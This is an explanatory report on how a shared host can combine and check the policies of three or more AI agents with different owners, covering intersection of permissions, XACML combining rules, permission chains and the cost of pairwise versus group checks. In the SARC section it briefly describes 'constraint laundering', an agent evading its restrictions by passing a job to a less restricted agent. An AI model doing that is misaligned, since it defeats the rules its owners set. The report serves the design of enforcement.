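# Policy conflicts among three or more AI agents on one host: checking pairs or checking the whole group

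## Agents that share a host and the rules they bring

An AI agent is a program that works toward a goal over several steps and acts on other systems along the way. Examples in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) include customer-support agents that issue refunds, travel agents that reserve seats and rooms, and finance agents that start transfers. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study by Australia's Gradient Institute, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, the software around it carries the step out, and the model reads the result before planning the next step.

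*Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management* (Janz, Camacho and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an entity to which an owner has delegated goals. The owner can be a person, a department or a company, and need not be the firm that trained the model. The owner also gives the agent a policy, meaning the rules it must follow. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the same agent with the same task may take a different path on each run. The policy therefore sets out what the agent may and must do, instead of scripting each step.

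A host is the machine, device, codebase or network that several agents share and act on. Agents that do so at the same time are co-resident agents, even if they never exchange messages. Reid and colleagues define a link between two agents as any channel through which one can affect the other, and reading and writing the same file system is enough. When two agents with different owners share a host, a common approach is to allow only what both policies permit. This report examines what happens to that approach as the number of agents grows to three, ten or fifty.

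### How agents with different owners end up together

Agents can meet because someone connects them on purpose. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), in its summary of *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, notes that they can also meet by accident, when they get separate tasks in the same environment. Accidental meetings matter more here because nobody has thought about the agents as a group.

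Phones are the most familiar case. Samsung's Galaxy phones already offered two assistants, Samsung's Bixby and Google's Gemini. In *Galaxy AI Expands Multi-Agent Ecosystem To Give Users More Choice and Flexibility* (2026), Samsung announced that its coming flagship models would add a third, Perplexity, with links to the phone's notes, calendar, reminders and photo gallery. Samsung justifies the addition with internal research that found nearly eight in ten users rely on more than two types of AI agent, though those agents may not all run on one phone. Gemini can already work on tasks in the background. According to Rao (2026), in *One UI 9.5 may bring AI agent capabilities to Bixby*, a leaked version of Bixby can too, so two agents may soon be working on the same phone without the user watching either.

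Regulation is also opening hosts to more agents. In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open Android to competing assistants, which will then be able to act inside apps for the user (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). Google objects that giving outside apps such deep permissions bypasses safety guardrails. It has until July 2027 to make the changes (Telecompaper, *Google given a year to open up Android to other AI assistants*).

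Several agents can also work on one software project. In *Pick your agent*, GitHub (2026) invites developers to give its own Copilot, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex the same task in the same repository (the store that holds a project's code) and compare the results. GitHub says that all three have access to the repository's instructions and policies, and that an enterprise's administrators choose which agents may work there.

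In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests, or proposed code changes, that agents had opened across 2,807 repositories. At least two of these pull requests were open at the same time in 40.2% of the repositories, but different agents were active at once in only 122, about 4%. This is the best count available, but it does not quite measure how often agents with different owners overlap, because it sorts pull requests by product. Two developers who each run Codex under their own rules count as one agent, while one developer who runs Codex and Cursor counts as two.

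In telecommunications, agents now handle configuration, capacity, fault response and service quality, often on the same equipment. In an Internet-Draft, which is a work in progress and not a standard, Janz and colleagues describe how these agents overlap in what they watch, what they control and what they would change. The problem is older than language models, and mobile-network standards have long included ways to coordinate automatic functions that compete over the same radio settings.

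Buildings are the least settled case. In *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, Ghoroghi (2026) expects occupants, owners, operators and regulators each to have agents acting for them in the same building, and writes that agents are arriving "vendor by vendor, one building at a time". The paper is a research agenda and does not report on a working building of that kind, though it cites learning systems that already adjust heating in commercial buildings.

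The cases show that the practice exists but is still new. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that few organisations were deliberately building systems of connected agents as of mid-2026. The exceptions included agents that work for different people in one organisation and come into contact through documents, calendars and codebases.

### What a policy contains

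Software policies long predate AI agents, and standards bodies have already named their parts. *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (Iannella and Villata, 2018) is a World Wide Web Consortium standard for writing machine-readable policies. It was designed with the use of digital content in mind, such as who may play a film, but its vocabulary applies to agents with little change.

- A permission makes an action available to the agent. A building operator might let a tenant's agent change the temperature setting.
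- A prohibition rules an action out. A developer might forbid a coding agent to delete files.
- An obligation requires an action. A hospital might require its agent to log every record it opens. (The standard calls this a duty.)
- A limit attaches a condition to another rule, such as a time, a place or an amount. The standard's term is constraint.

Real rules mix these. One of Ghoroghi's examples combines a permission with a limit by letting a tenant's agent relax the building's comfort band, the range of acceptable temperatures, by up to one degree.

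An agent's permission set consists of all the actions its policy allows. When agents must act jointly, each agent's permission set consists of the options its policy allows for the joint action.

### When policies conflict, and when something else has gone wrong

A policy conflict occurs when no available action satisfies every policy that applies. Janz and colleagues take an example from network standards in which one instruction requires a mobile cell's data rate to stay below 5 megabits per second and another requires it to exceed 8.

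*Terminology for Policy-Based Management* (Westerinen, 2001) says that a policy conflict occurs when the actions of two rules contradict each other while the conditions of both are met. This older definition covers the mobile cell, but it is narrower than the definition used here because it is limited to two rules, rather than all the policies that apply.

A rule can get in the way without causing a policy conflict. In *Samsung quietly expands Modes and Routines with AI and 7 presets*, Siddiqui (2026) tested a feature that lets a Galaxy phone put a question to an assistant automatically. With Perplexity, it ran hands-free. With Gemini, the question appeared but the user had to tap to send it, because Google's app blocks Samsung's request to do so. This is not a policy conflict by the definition above, because both companies' software accepts filling in the question and waiting for the tap.

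People also use the word "conflict" for clashes of goals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "miscoordination" for cases where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and "conflict" for cases where agents with different goals fail to. This scheme sorts failures by the agents' goals, so a policy conflict can fall into either category. Suppose two agents both need tonight's joint backup to succeed, but one owner requires a copy in another building and the other forbids the data to leave this one. The agents share a goal, but their rules conflict. Goals can also clash when the rules don't. In a network, one agent may tilt an antenna to improve coverage while another undoes the gain by saving power, and neither has to break a rule.

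The line between a trade-off and a policy conflict is not always sharp, because owners sometimes write goals as rules. An instruction to keep bandwidth high is a goal, while a minimum bandwidth is a limit that an agent can violate. Janz and colleagues describe a case with a minimum bandwidth and a maximum cost, and note that it is usually impossible to know in advance whether a given pair of thresholds can both hold. The agents face a trade-off if both can hold and a policy conflict if they cannot.

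Technical collisions, in which two agents write to the same file and the system cannot keep both versions, are a separate matter. Xu and colleagues measured them by merging pairs of pull requests that had been open at the same time, using one pair from each repository. Git failed to merge 48 of 115 pairs from different agents (41.7%) and 119 of 601 pairs from the same agent (19.8%). *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a smaller gap, 31.8% against 20.9%, in a filtered sample. Both comparisons suggest that mixing agents makes collisions more likely, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

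Neither comparison measures policy conflicts. Git compares text, not the owners' policies, so two agents with identical policies can still make conflicting edits to the same line of code, while two with incompatible policies can edit different files and merge without trouble. Janz and colleagues recommend putting actions in sequence when the outcome depends on which agent goes first, but sequencing can't resolve a conflict between rules that require a cell to run both below 5 and above 8 megabits a second.

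Westerinen distinguishes another kind of failure, the policy error, which occurs when an attempt to carry out a rule fails, perhaps because the device cannot do what the rule requires. This can happen even when the rules agree entirely, because the fault lies in the equipment or its current state.

### Four jobs for whoever runs the host

Someone who runs a shared host has to combine the policies, find the conflicts, decide how to resolve them and enforce the decision. These are separate tasks, but they are easy to confuse, and products marketed as a way to "govern" agents tend to treat them as one.

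Policies are usually combined by taking their intersection, the actions that every policy under consideration allows. A conflict is a situation in which no action is left. Some conflicts, like the two data rates, can be found by reading the rules. Janz and colleagues warn that others appear only when the system tries to meet all its instructions at once, and a checker that only reads rules will miss them.

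Deciding means choosing what happens when the policies cannot all be satisfied, using a precedence rule fixed in advance or an arbiter with authority over the agents. Enforcing means letting only actions consistent with the decision reach the commit, the moment when a proposed action takes effect on the host.

Network engineers have long kept part of this division. Westerinen distinguishes a policy decision point, which works out what the rules require, from a policy enforcement point, which applies the answer. A "decision" in this sense can be the routine evaluation of one request, with no dispute to settle. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* argues for a related separation of policies from the tools that agents use, so that the people who write the rules can change them without rewriting every tool.

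Keeping the jobs apart is useful in practice because each can fail while the others work. An arbiter with full authority cannot resolve a conflict that nobody has found, and a correct decision has no effect if an agent can bypass it by writing directly to the database.

### Who could set rules for the whole group

Each owner writes a policy for one agent. A rule about the agents' combined behavior, or about whose policy gives way, must come from someone with some authority over all of them. Whether anyone has that authority depends on the deployment. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

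| Tier | Who governs | Who could set rules for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | That organisation, on its own authority |
| Federated governance | Several organisations accept a shared framework | The parties by agreement, or a mediating party that sets the terms |
| Open environments | No common governor | Nobody by default; participants may adopt shared standards voluntarily |

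Agents that use the same technology can fall into different tiers. In the Department's examples, coding agents fall under singular governance when they work on a company's private codebase, and under federated governance when they work on one that two organisations develop together. The tier depends on the minimum that the agents have in common, so adding one agent can change it. Nine in-house agents have a single governor, but their dealings with a tenth agent from an unknown owner do not.

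In an open environment, an organisation can limit what its own agent may do, or let it deal only with agents that meet the same voluntary standards. The second option needs infrastructure, such as registers of agent identities, that is not yet widely established.

Phones don't fit this scheme neatly. Samsung chooses which assistants get deep access to its devices, which makes it the obvious candidate to set rules for all of them. But Google's app can block a request from Samsung's own software, so controlling the host does not mean controlling every agent on it. The buildings in Ghoroghi's paper are even further from having common rules. The paper describes agents arriving without a coordinated governance framework, and proposes higher-order rules that would bind every agent in the building, regardless of who made the agent.

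### A clinic with three agents

The later steps use an invented example in which a clinic's server hosts three agents, each with a different owner. The Booking agent manages appointments, the Billing agent prepares invoices, and the Records agent maintains patient files.

The three agents must store one joint patient summary. It could go to a cloud service in the European Union, a cloud service in the United States, or the clinic's own premises. Because all three agents take part in storing it, all three policies apply. Each policy lists the places it permits and forbids all others.

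| Agent | EU cloud | US cloud | On site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking | Permitted | Permitted | Not permitted |
| Billing | Not permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Records | Permitted | Not permitted | Permitted |

The agents also share the server's database. Each owner's policy allows its agent up to 40 database calls a minute. The server can handle 100 calls a minute in total, but none of the three policies includes this limit.

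The clinic's agents have three different owners, so its governance is not singular. It counts as federated if those owners have accepted a common set of rules, for instance as a condition of using the server.

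## Combining the policies of two agents, then of many

In a survey of how developers enforce rules on AI applications, Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, finds that the usual tools handle one policy at a time, although a real application has to satisfy several at once. Whoever runs a shared host therefore has to do the combining. For two agents it takes five steps:

1. Put both policies into one vocabulary, so that a place, file or action has the same name in each.
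2. Settle what silence means, that is, whether an agent may take an action that its policy does not mention.
3. Intersect the permission sets, keeping only the actions that both policies allow.
4. Pool the prohibitions and obligations, so that the joint action has to respect all of them.
5. Test whether the agents can still meet every obligation without breaking a prohibition.

In the clinic, Booking's and Billing's policies already use the same three names for the places where the patient summary could go, and each policy forbids whatever it does not list. That takes care of the first two steps. The third is a single intersection:

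{EU cloud, US cloud} ∩ {US cloud, on site} = {US cloud}

Neither policy contains an obligation about the summary, so these two agents can store it in the US cloud and nowhere else.

The last step matters once an owner adds an obligation. Suppose Billing's owner requires the agents to put a copy of any cloud-stored summary on the clinic's premises by the end of the day. The intersection is still the US cloud, but Booking's policy forbids storing the summary on site, so the two agents cannot use the US cloud without eventually breaking one of the policies. A checker that stops after the intersection will approve the upload, and the conflict will appear only when the copy is due.

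When two policies set different numeric limits, *Authenticated Workflows* (2026), a design for securing agents, takes the lower one. That is right for a maximum, but for a minimum, such as how long to keep a record, the higher number is stricter. Both limits must also apply to the same thing. Booking and Billing may each make 40 database calls a minute, but each limit covers only one agent's calls, so together their policies allow 80.

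### Mismatched names and missing rules

Suppose Booking's policy calls the American service "US cloud" and Billing's calls it "us-east". A program that compares the names finds no match and reports a conflict that does not exist. Different names can also hide a real conflict, which is worse. If Billing's policy forbids "EU cloud" and the host allows anything that no policy forbids, the host will allow a request to store the summary in "Frankfurt", because that name matches no prohibition.

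One remedy is to write rules about classes of things. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) describe a prototype that does this, AgenticRei, in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*. If a hospital forbids agents to read protected health information, the rule covers genetic test results as soon as someone classifies them as such. They warn that if a rule lists individual types instead, a new type stays "silently unprotected" until a person notices. This is a danger mainly where some broad permission already covers the new type. If the host forbids everything unlisted, agents cannot access the new type. Classes reduce the work, but someone still has to declare that Frankfurt belongs to the EU cloud.

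Names can also differ because the owners are describing different things. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a permission, which names an interface, from an effect, which names a consequence. One owner may regulate a tool called "export" and another a tool called "upload", though either would put a copy of the summary in the United States. The paper proposes writing authority in terms of effects, specifying the action, the resource, the recipient and the amount. Two policies written that way are easier to compare, but the comparison depends on an accurate description of what each tool does. If "export" also emails a copy to someone and its description omits this, the intersection will be wrong.

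A missing rule causes similar trouble. If the host forbids unlisted actions and Billing's owner forgets to list the US cloud, Booking and Billing appear to have no common option. This is inconvenient, but no data goes anywhere it shouldn't. If the host instead allows unlisted actions, and Booking's owner left "on site" off the list believing that this would forbid it, the agents may store the summary on site against the owner's wishes.

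Older access-control systems often treat the absence of a relevant rule as a separate answer. In XACML, a widely used access-rule language maintained by the standards body OASIS, a policy can return permit, deny, not applicable (it has no rule for this request) or indeterminate (something went wrong). When the answer is "not applicable", the software that enforces the decision must still allow or refuse the request. *Access Control Policy Combining* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2009) explains that XACML 2.0 defines one version of that software that refuses, one that allows, and one whose behavior the standard leaves undefined. Two hosts with identical policies can therefore handle the same request in opposite ways.

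*A Simple and Expressive Semantic Framework for Policy Composition in Access Control* (2007) uses four answers: grant, deny, conflict and unspecified. Distinguishing conflict from unspecified helps when agents have different owners, because someone has to decide between the owners to resolve a conflict, whereas a gap in the rules only needs a new rule.

### What recent designs do with the combined rules

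*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes an architecture for agents in regulated work. It separates hard constraints, which an agent must never break, from soft constraints, which carry a penalty. An action may go ahead only if no agent's hard constraint blocks it, and if no action is left, the system escalates the problem. When several soft constraints overlap, SARC counts only the largest penalty, not the sum, so that a regulation cited by two agents counts once. The drawback is that several unrelated objections also count no more than the largest one, unless the software can tell which constraints overlap.

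SARC also requires the host's operator to declare, for each type of action, whether all the relevant owners must authorize it or any one of them is enough. By default, all must. An operator might choose "any one" for emergencies, when any senior clinician can approve an exception. These rules are sensible but largely untested. In Besanson's simulation, SARC allowed no hard violations, compared with about 27 per 1,000 orders when checks came only afterwards. But the simulated task had only one purchasing agent, so it provides little evidence about combining several agents' rules.

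A yes-or-no answer is sometimes too crude. *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) defines a function that takes two robots' policies, the capability one robot wants from the other, and the task's context, and returns allow, deny or review. "Review" passes an unclear case to a higher level. In one scenario, two robots ask a third to carry something at the same moment. The function returns "review", and a human supervisor puts the more urgent delivery first. The software never silently overrides a robot's own denial.

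In a simulated fleet of four robots, removing the function raised policy violations from 0.46 to 0.64 per run and barely changed the share of tasks completed. The same team designed both the system and the scenarios.

The function is also hard to extend to a third robot. It takes two policies but returns a verdict rather than a combined policy, so its output cannot be combined with a third policy. Qin and colleagues require a fleet task to satisfy all the "required" local policies but give no formula for more than two. An operator could run the function on every pair and treat a single "deny" as final, but checking every pair is not always equivalent to checking the whole group.

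AgenticRei's main contribution is how it handles obligations, which it attaches to permissions. For example, an agent may install software on a managed machine but must then notify the chief information security officer. AgenticRei registers the obligation with a deadline and raises an alert if the agent misses it. An owner can also write a dispensation, which waives an obligation in stated circumstances. In one example, a bank's payment agent must report certain transactions to the authorities unless the other party is legally exempt.

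This makes obligations easy to pool, since each one stays with the permission that triggers it, but it does not test whether the agents can meet them all. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying policy language does not check for conflicts in advance, and the agent receives the obligation along with the result of the action. If the clinic relied on this, the summary would already be in the US cloud when Billing's agent learned that it also had to put a copy on site.

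### Permissions along a chain of calls

Agents often act through one another, which raises the question of whose permissions apply. SARC's answer is to intersect the authority of everyone in the chain, from the person or agent that made the original request to the agent that finally acts. If the authorities are A₀, A₁ and so on up to Aₖ, the last agent acts with

A₀ ∩ A₁ ∩ … ∩ Aₖ

Adding another agent to the chain can shrink this set but never enlarge it. If the set is empty, SARC stops the work. The rule prevents an agent from gaining authority by calling another agent with broader tool access. SARC has a separate rule against what Besanson calls constraint laundering, in which an agent evades restrictions by handing the job to a less restricted agent. The second agent inherits the first one's hard constraints, and if it lacks the information to check one, an agent further up the chain checks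 it.

Programmers have intersected permissions along a chain since at least 1998, when Java 1.2 did so for ordinary code with a method called stack inspection. A running program has a stack of functions that have been called but have not yet finished. When code tried to do something sensitive, such as open a file, Java refused unless every caller on the stack had permission. This prevented an untrusted program from reading a private file by getting a trusted library to read it.

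Java's designers also needed an exception to strict intersection. A program without permission to read files may still need to display text, and the library that draws the text has to read a font file. Java let trusted code mark such a step as privileged, which stopped the inspection at that point. SARC has no equivalent, because authority along its chain can only narrow. In the clinic, suppose Booking is not allowed to open patient files but needs to know whether a patient requires a wheelchair-accessible room. Under strict intersection, Records cannot open the file to answer. A Java-style exception would let it answer, but Records would then be responsible for revealing nothing more.

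Intersecting the policies along a chain also requires knowing every member of the chain. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that existing identity systems typically report only one member, such as the original user or the immediate caller. It proposes passing the whole chain to the policy checker as a single "composite principal".

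### From two policies to fifty

Intersection extends easily to any number of policies because order and grouping do not affect the result:

- A ∩ B = B ∩ A
- (A ∩ B) ∩ C = A ∩ (B ∩ C)

The host can intersect the first two permission sets, then intersect the result with each remaining set in turn. This takes n − 1 operations for n policies, so fifty policies take 49. In the clinic, the second operation brings in Records and leaves an empty set. Because A ∩ A = A, counting the same policy twice, as can happen when two agents have the same owner, doesn't change the result.

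Policies contain more than permissions, but the other parts can behave the same way. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) combines each part with its own operation. It intersects the tools and data that the agents may use, takes the smaller budget, requires human approval if either policy does, and keeps every duty to record evidence. Each operation gives the same result in any order or grouping, and so does their combination. Adding a policy can never add a tool, raise a budget or remove an approval. *Authenticated Workflows* has a similar theorem that adding policies can only narrow permissions.

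These guarantees ensure only that the combined policy is never too permissive, so a policy that forbids everything would also meet them. They do not establish whether the agents can carry out all their accumulated duties.

### Which combining rules work two at a time

Intersection is one way to combine policies. XACML offers several others, and Li and colleagues worked out which of them an engine can apply two policies at a time. Their method uses a table that gives the combined answer for every pair of answers. The engine combines the answers of the first two policies, then combines that result with the third policy's answer, and so on. This works only if each intermediate answer contains all the information needed for the next step.

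The table below covers XACML's four best-known rules and adds majority vote. The last column shows each rule's result for on-site storage of the summary, which Booking denies and Billing permits.

| Rule | What it does | Works two at a time? | Does order matter? | Store on site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Any denial wins | Yes | No | Deny |
| Permit-overrides | Any permission wins | Yes | No | Permit |
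| First-applicable | The first policy with an answer wins | Yes | Yes | Depends which policy comes first |
| Only-one-applicable | Uses the answer if exactly one policy applies; reports an error if several do | Yes | No | Error |
| Majority vote | The more common answer wins | No | No | Tie |

The only-one-applicable rule works because the engine carries forward the error it records when two policies apply. If it recorded "not applicable" instead, a third applicable policy would look like the only one, and the engine would return its answer. ITU's edition of XACML (2013) lists the rule, but OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft successor to XACML, removes it.

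Majority vote cannot be computed by combining answers two at a time. Suppose three policies answer permit, permit and deny, so the majority is for permitting. The engine combines the first two answers into "permit", then combines that with the remaining "deny" and gets a tie. A different table would not help, because the same entry, for "permit" and "deny", would have to be a tie to be right about two policies and "permit" to be right about these three.

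The running answer does not record that the first "permit" came from two policies. Li and colleagues get around this by counting how many policies give each answer and applying the rule to the totals. A majority rule therefore takes only one pass through the policies, but it cannot be built by combining them two at a time. The same is true of a rule that requires at least two approvals, which many businesses use for large payments.

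Deny-overrides is the only rule in the table that always enforces every owner's prohibitions. It gives the same result as intersection when every policy returns either permit or deny. When some policies return neither, it is looser than intersection, because one permit is enough if no policy denies the request. Li and colleagues noted in 2009 that XACML had no combining rule that permits a request only when both policies permit it.

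The draft successor makes this possible, but its "deny-unless-permit" rule is less cautious than its name suggests. It permits a request as soon as any one policy does, so Billing's permission would override Booking's denial. The safe arrangement is to apply deny-unless-permit to each owner's policy separately, so that any request the policy doesn't cover is denied, and then to combine the results with deny-overrides.

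Errors also complicate combining policies. Suppose the service that holds Billing's policy is down. XACML 2.0's version of deny-overrides for whole policies treats an error as a denial, and Li and colleagues give an example in which it refuses a request that no rule forbids. They prefer to consider each decision the unavailable policy could have returned. If Booking denies the request, the answer is "deny" whatever Billing's policy contains, but if Booking permits it, the answer remains uncertain until the service is back.

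The choice of rule also affects which obligations the host collects. Under permit-overrides, the engine can stop at the first permission and never read the obligations in the remaining policies. The order of the policies may therefore change the list of obligations, though it doesn't change the decision. Under deny-overrides, the engine must read every policy before it can permit anything, so it finds every obligation attached to a permission.

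### Whose policies count

All of these methods need a list of policies to combine. The host could list the policies of only the agents taking part in an action, or those of every co-resident agent. This choice matters for most actions, but not for the patient summary, because all three agents take part in it.

Booking sends appointment reminders alone. If only participants' policies count, only Booking's applies. If every resident's policy counts, Billing's and Records' apply too, and neither mentions reminders. The clinic treats silence as a prohibition, so Booking could not send reminders. Counting every resident's policy this way would block almost every action on a host with fifty specialized agents.

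Applying the policies of every agent on the host works only if agents not involved in an action can block it only through explicit prohibitions. Even then, an owner who writes "no messages to patients" with one agent in mind would stop all the others from sending any. SARC deals with this by labeling each constraint with whose authority it concerns. A regulatory constraint typically covers everyone, while an operational one typically covers only the party that set it.

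Counting only participants keeps the agents useful but leaves bystanders unprotected. Booking could delete a shared folder that Records depends on, and Records' policy would not apply. Someone could also remove a conflict by removing a participant. Suppose Records saves patient files in a shared folder, and Booking and Billing write the summary from those files and store it themselves. Only Booking's and Billing's policies then apply, so the summary can be stored in the US cloud, which Records' policy forbids. SARC's rules for chains of calls would not catch this, because Records never called the other agents.

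A compromise is to attach some rules to the resource. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) allows an organization or a resource's owner to impose constraints that apply no matter who is acting. The host would then combine the participants' policies with the rules attached to the resources the action affects. In the clinic, the owner of Records would attach the ban on the US cloud to the patient files, and the ban would apply whether or not the Records agent took part.

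This seems the best default for a host with many owners, but owners have to write rules for their data as well as for their agents, and the host has to know what an action will affect before allowing it. The host could get this information from a description of each tool's effects, as proposed in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, if the description is accurate. The host would also have to track where information came from, because a summary of Records' files is a new file, and the ban does not automatically apply to it.

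## How the number of checks grows

Combining fifty policies takes 49 operations, yet a host with fifty agents has 1,225 pairs of agents and more than a quadrillion possible groups. These numbers count different things, and nobody has to do all of the work that the larger ones suggest. For n agents:

- intersecting all the policies takes n − 1 operations
- there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs
- there are n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples
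- there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 groups of two or more, which is every subset except the empty one and the n agents on their own

| Agents | Operations to intersect all | Pairs | Triples | Groups of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 26 |
| 10 | 9 | 45 | 120 | 1,013 |
| 50 | 49 | 1,225 | 19,600 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 99 | 4,950 | 161,700 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

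The last column is so large because any subset of the agents might take a joint action, and each subset has its own policies to combine. The host can wait until an agent proposes an action and then intersect only the participants' policies.

If all fifty policies share an option, every smaller group shares it too, so a single intersection shows that no group conflicts. If the intersection is empty, smaller groups may still be compatible. The clinic's three policies have no storage place in common, but any two of the agents still share a place to store a summary: Booking and Billing in the US cloud, Booking and Records in the EU cloud, and Billing and Records on site.

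Comparing individual rules takes far more work than comparing agents. If each agent has 50 rules, two agents have 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of rules to compare. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so they have 45 × 2,500 = 112,500 pairs of rules, and fifty agents have just over three million.

### Why anyone would check pairs

Computing one intersection takes so little computer time that checking every pair needs a justification. Three reasons seem plausible: the policies are private, the owners have made agreements in pairs, or the rules are too complex to list as sets.

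Privacy is a weak reason to check pairs instead of the whole group, because pair checks can reveal more. If Booking compares its list with each of the others, its owner learns that Billing permits the US cloud but not the EU one, and that Records does the opposite. If the host collects all three lists and announces only that they share no option, each owner learns much less. Owners who don't trust the host can use private set intersection, a family of cryptographic protocols that find what two or more lists have in common without exposing the rest.

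Bilateral agreements are a better reason to check pairs. A contract between two owners can contain rules that appear in neither agent's policy, so that pair must be checked against the contract. Ten owners could have as many as 45 such contracts. In an open environment, where nobody sets rules for everyone, these contracts may be the only rules that owners share. Janz and colleagues note that negotiation needs no shared currency and lets agents keep their limits private. But when three agents act jointly, the host can still intersect their three policies and all the contracts between them in a single check.

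The strongest reason to compare policies in pairs is that some rules can't be written as a list of permitted options. Suppose each policy consists of 50 conditional permissions, such as "the EU cloud, for up to a year, if the patient has agreed". Intersecting two policies means combining every permission in one with every permission in the other, which can produce 2,500 combinations. Each further policy can multiply the total by 50, so ten policies could in principle produce about 10¹⁷. Most of these would be contradictory or redundant, but the checker has to process them to rule them out. Comparing the policies in pairs limits each comparison to 2,500 combinations.

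Telephone engineers ran into this problem decades ago, when companies sold features such as call waiting and call forwarding in flexible bundles and a feature's designer often did not know what else a customer would have. In *Feature Specification and Automatic Conflict Detection*, Felty and Namjoshi (2000) wrote each feature as a set of properties in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen over time. Under one property, the system must eventually forward an incoming call if a busy subscriber has call forwarding. Under another, a caller with a hidden number must hear an announcement if the subscriber rejects anonymous calls. Both properties apply when a caller with a hidden number reaches a busy subscriber who has both features, and the system cannot satisfy both.

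Such properties describe endless sequences of events, so a checker can't list the sequences and take the intersection. Felty and Namjoshi's tool instead searched for a sequence that satisfied both properties and about 45 background rules on how telephones work. One search could cover more than two features, but it would not replace the pair checks, because their definition counts a conflict only when the features can all be active together. Ten features may never all be active at once, even though two of them often are.

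### One new agent or one changed policy

When a fiftieth agent joins, the host can check the whole group in one operation by intersecting the new policy with the stored result for the other 49. Checking pairs requires 49 new checks, and checking triples requires 1,176.

A changed policy is different because the host has to remove the old version's effect. When checking pairs, the host repeats the 49 checks that involve the changed policy. When using the intersection, the work depends on whether the owner tightened or loosened the policy. If the owner only tightened it, the host just has to intersect the stored result with the new version. If the owner loosened it, the stored result will be missing any option that only the old version excluded, so the host has to recompute the intersection from scratch, which takes up to 49 operations.

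The host can avoid starting again by storing, for each option, the number of policies that forbid it. In the clinic, this number is one for each of the three places, because Billing forbids the EU cloud, Records forbids the US cloud and Booking forbids the clinic's own premises. If Billing's owner permits the EU cloud, the EU cloud's count falls to zero and all three agents can use it. The host updates only the counts of the options that the change affects.

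*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026), a study of how teams of agents fail even though each member acts correctly, distinguishes changed values from changed rules. If a budget has fallen since the last check, the host only has to read the new figure. But if an owner has added a rule, the host may need information it wasn't tracking, so it has to test again whether it tracks enough.

### Comparing only agents that can affect each other

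Most pairs of agents on a large host may have nothing to disagree about. In *Formal detection of feature interactions with logic programming and LOTOS*, Gorse, Logrippo and Sincennes (2005) observe that real telephone systems have hundreds of features, but that most are simple and so clearly separate that nobody needs to analyze them. If fifty agents fall into ten groups of five and share resources only within their own group, there are 100 pairs to check instead of 1,225.

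To do this, the host needs a record of what each agent touches. One example comes from O-RAN, a set of open specifications for mobile networks that lets an operator run apps from several vendors on one controller. *PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that gets a list of the settings each app controls from the app's developer. The tool counts two apps as being in direct conflict if their lists overlap.

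Agents can also affect each other without sharing a setting. For example, one app may switch off a base station while another adjusts that station's transmission power. PACIFISTA therefore records which settings influence other settings or the network's performance. A later design, *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026), keeps similar links in lookup tables. Neither record covers influences nobody has noticed yet. In the clinic, a list of the files each agent opens would not link two agents that use different files, even though they share the server's limit of 100 database calls a minute.

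### Checking each agent against a common policy

An operator can also write one common policy and check each agent against it once, so fifty agents need fifty checks. What this achieves depends on whether the policy specifies what owners must permit or only what they must forbid.

Suppose the clinic requires every agent to permit on-site storage. Three checks, one per agent, show that only Booking doesn't. Once its owner agrees to permit it, all three agents will have an option in common. The same holds for fifty agents, because any option that every policy must permit is in the intersection. If the clinic instead forbids storage outside the three listed places, all three agents already pass but still have no place in common.

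### When decisions depend on one another

The patient summary requires only one decision, its location. When agents have several linked decisions to make, the cost depends on how the rules link them. Heng gives the time for an exact check as roughly

n · d^(w+1)

Here n is now the number of decisions rather than agents, d is the number of options for each decision, and w is the treewidth, which measures how densely the agents' concerns overlap.

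Suppose the clinic's agents must also agree on how long to keep the summary and who may read it, with three options for each decision. Booking has a rule that links the place to the storage period, and Billing has one that links the period to the readers. The checker never has to consider more than two decisions at once. It can first test the nine combinations of place and period and mark each period that works with at least one place. It can then drop the places and test the marked periods with the reader options, which adds at most nine combinations.

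If Records has a rule that links the readers to the place, the checker can no longer discard the places, because a period that works only with the US cloud may require readers that Records forbids there. The checker has to consider all three decisions together, which means 27 combinations.

Treewidth is one less than the largest number of decisions the checker must consider together when it takes them in the best possible order. The treewidth is 1 in the first version of the example and 2 in the second.

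The difference is small with three decisions but much larger with more. A hundred decisions linked in a chain, with ten options each, have a treewidth of 1 and take about 100 × 10² = 10,000 steps. Five such decisions that are all linked to one another have a treewidth of 4 and take about 5 × 10⁵ = 500,000 steps. Heng concludes that keeping a hundred agents in a pipeline consistent can take less computation than doing so for five tightly coupled ones, and adds that no method can substantially remove the exponential dependence on width for rules in general. The number of agents is therefore a poor guide to how much computation a check needs, and a map of which decisions the rules link gives a better estimate. A single rule that mentions ten decisions makes the treewidth at least 9.

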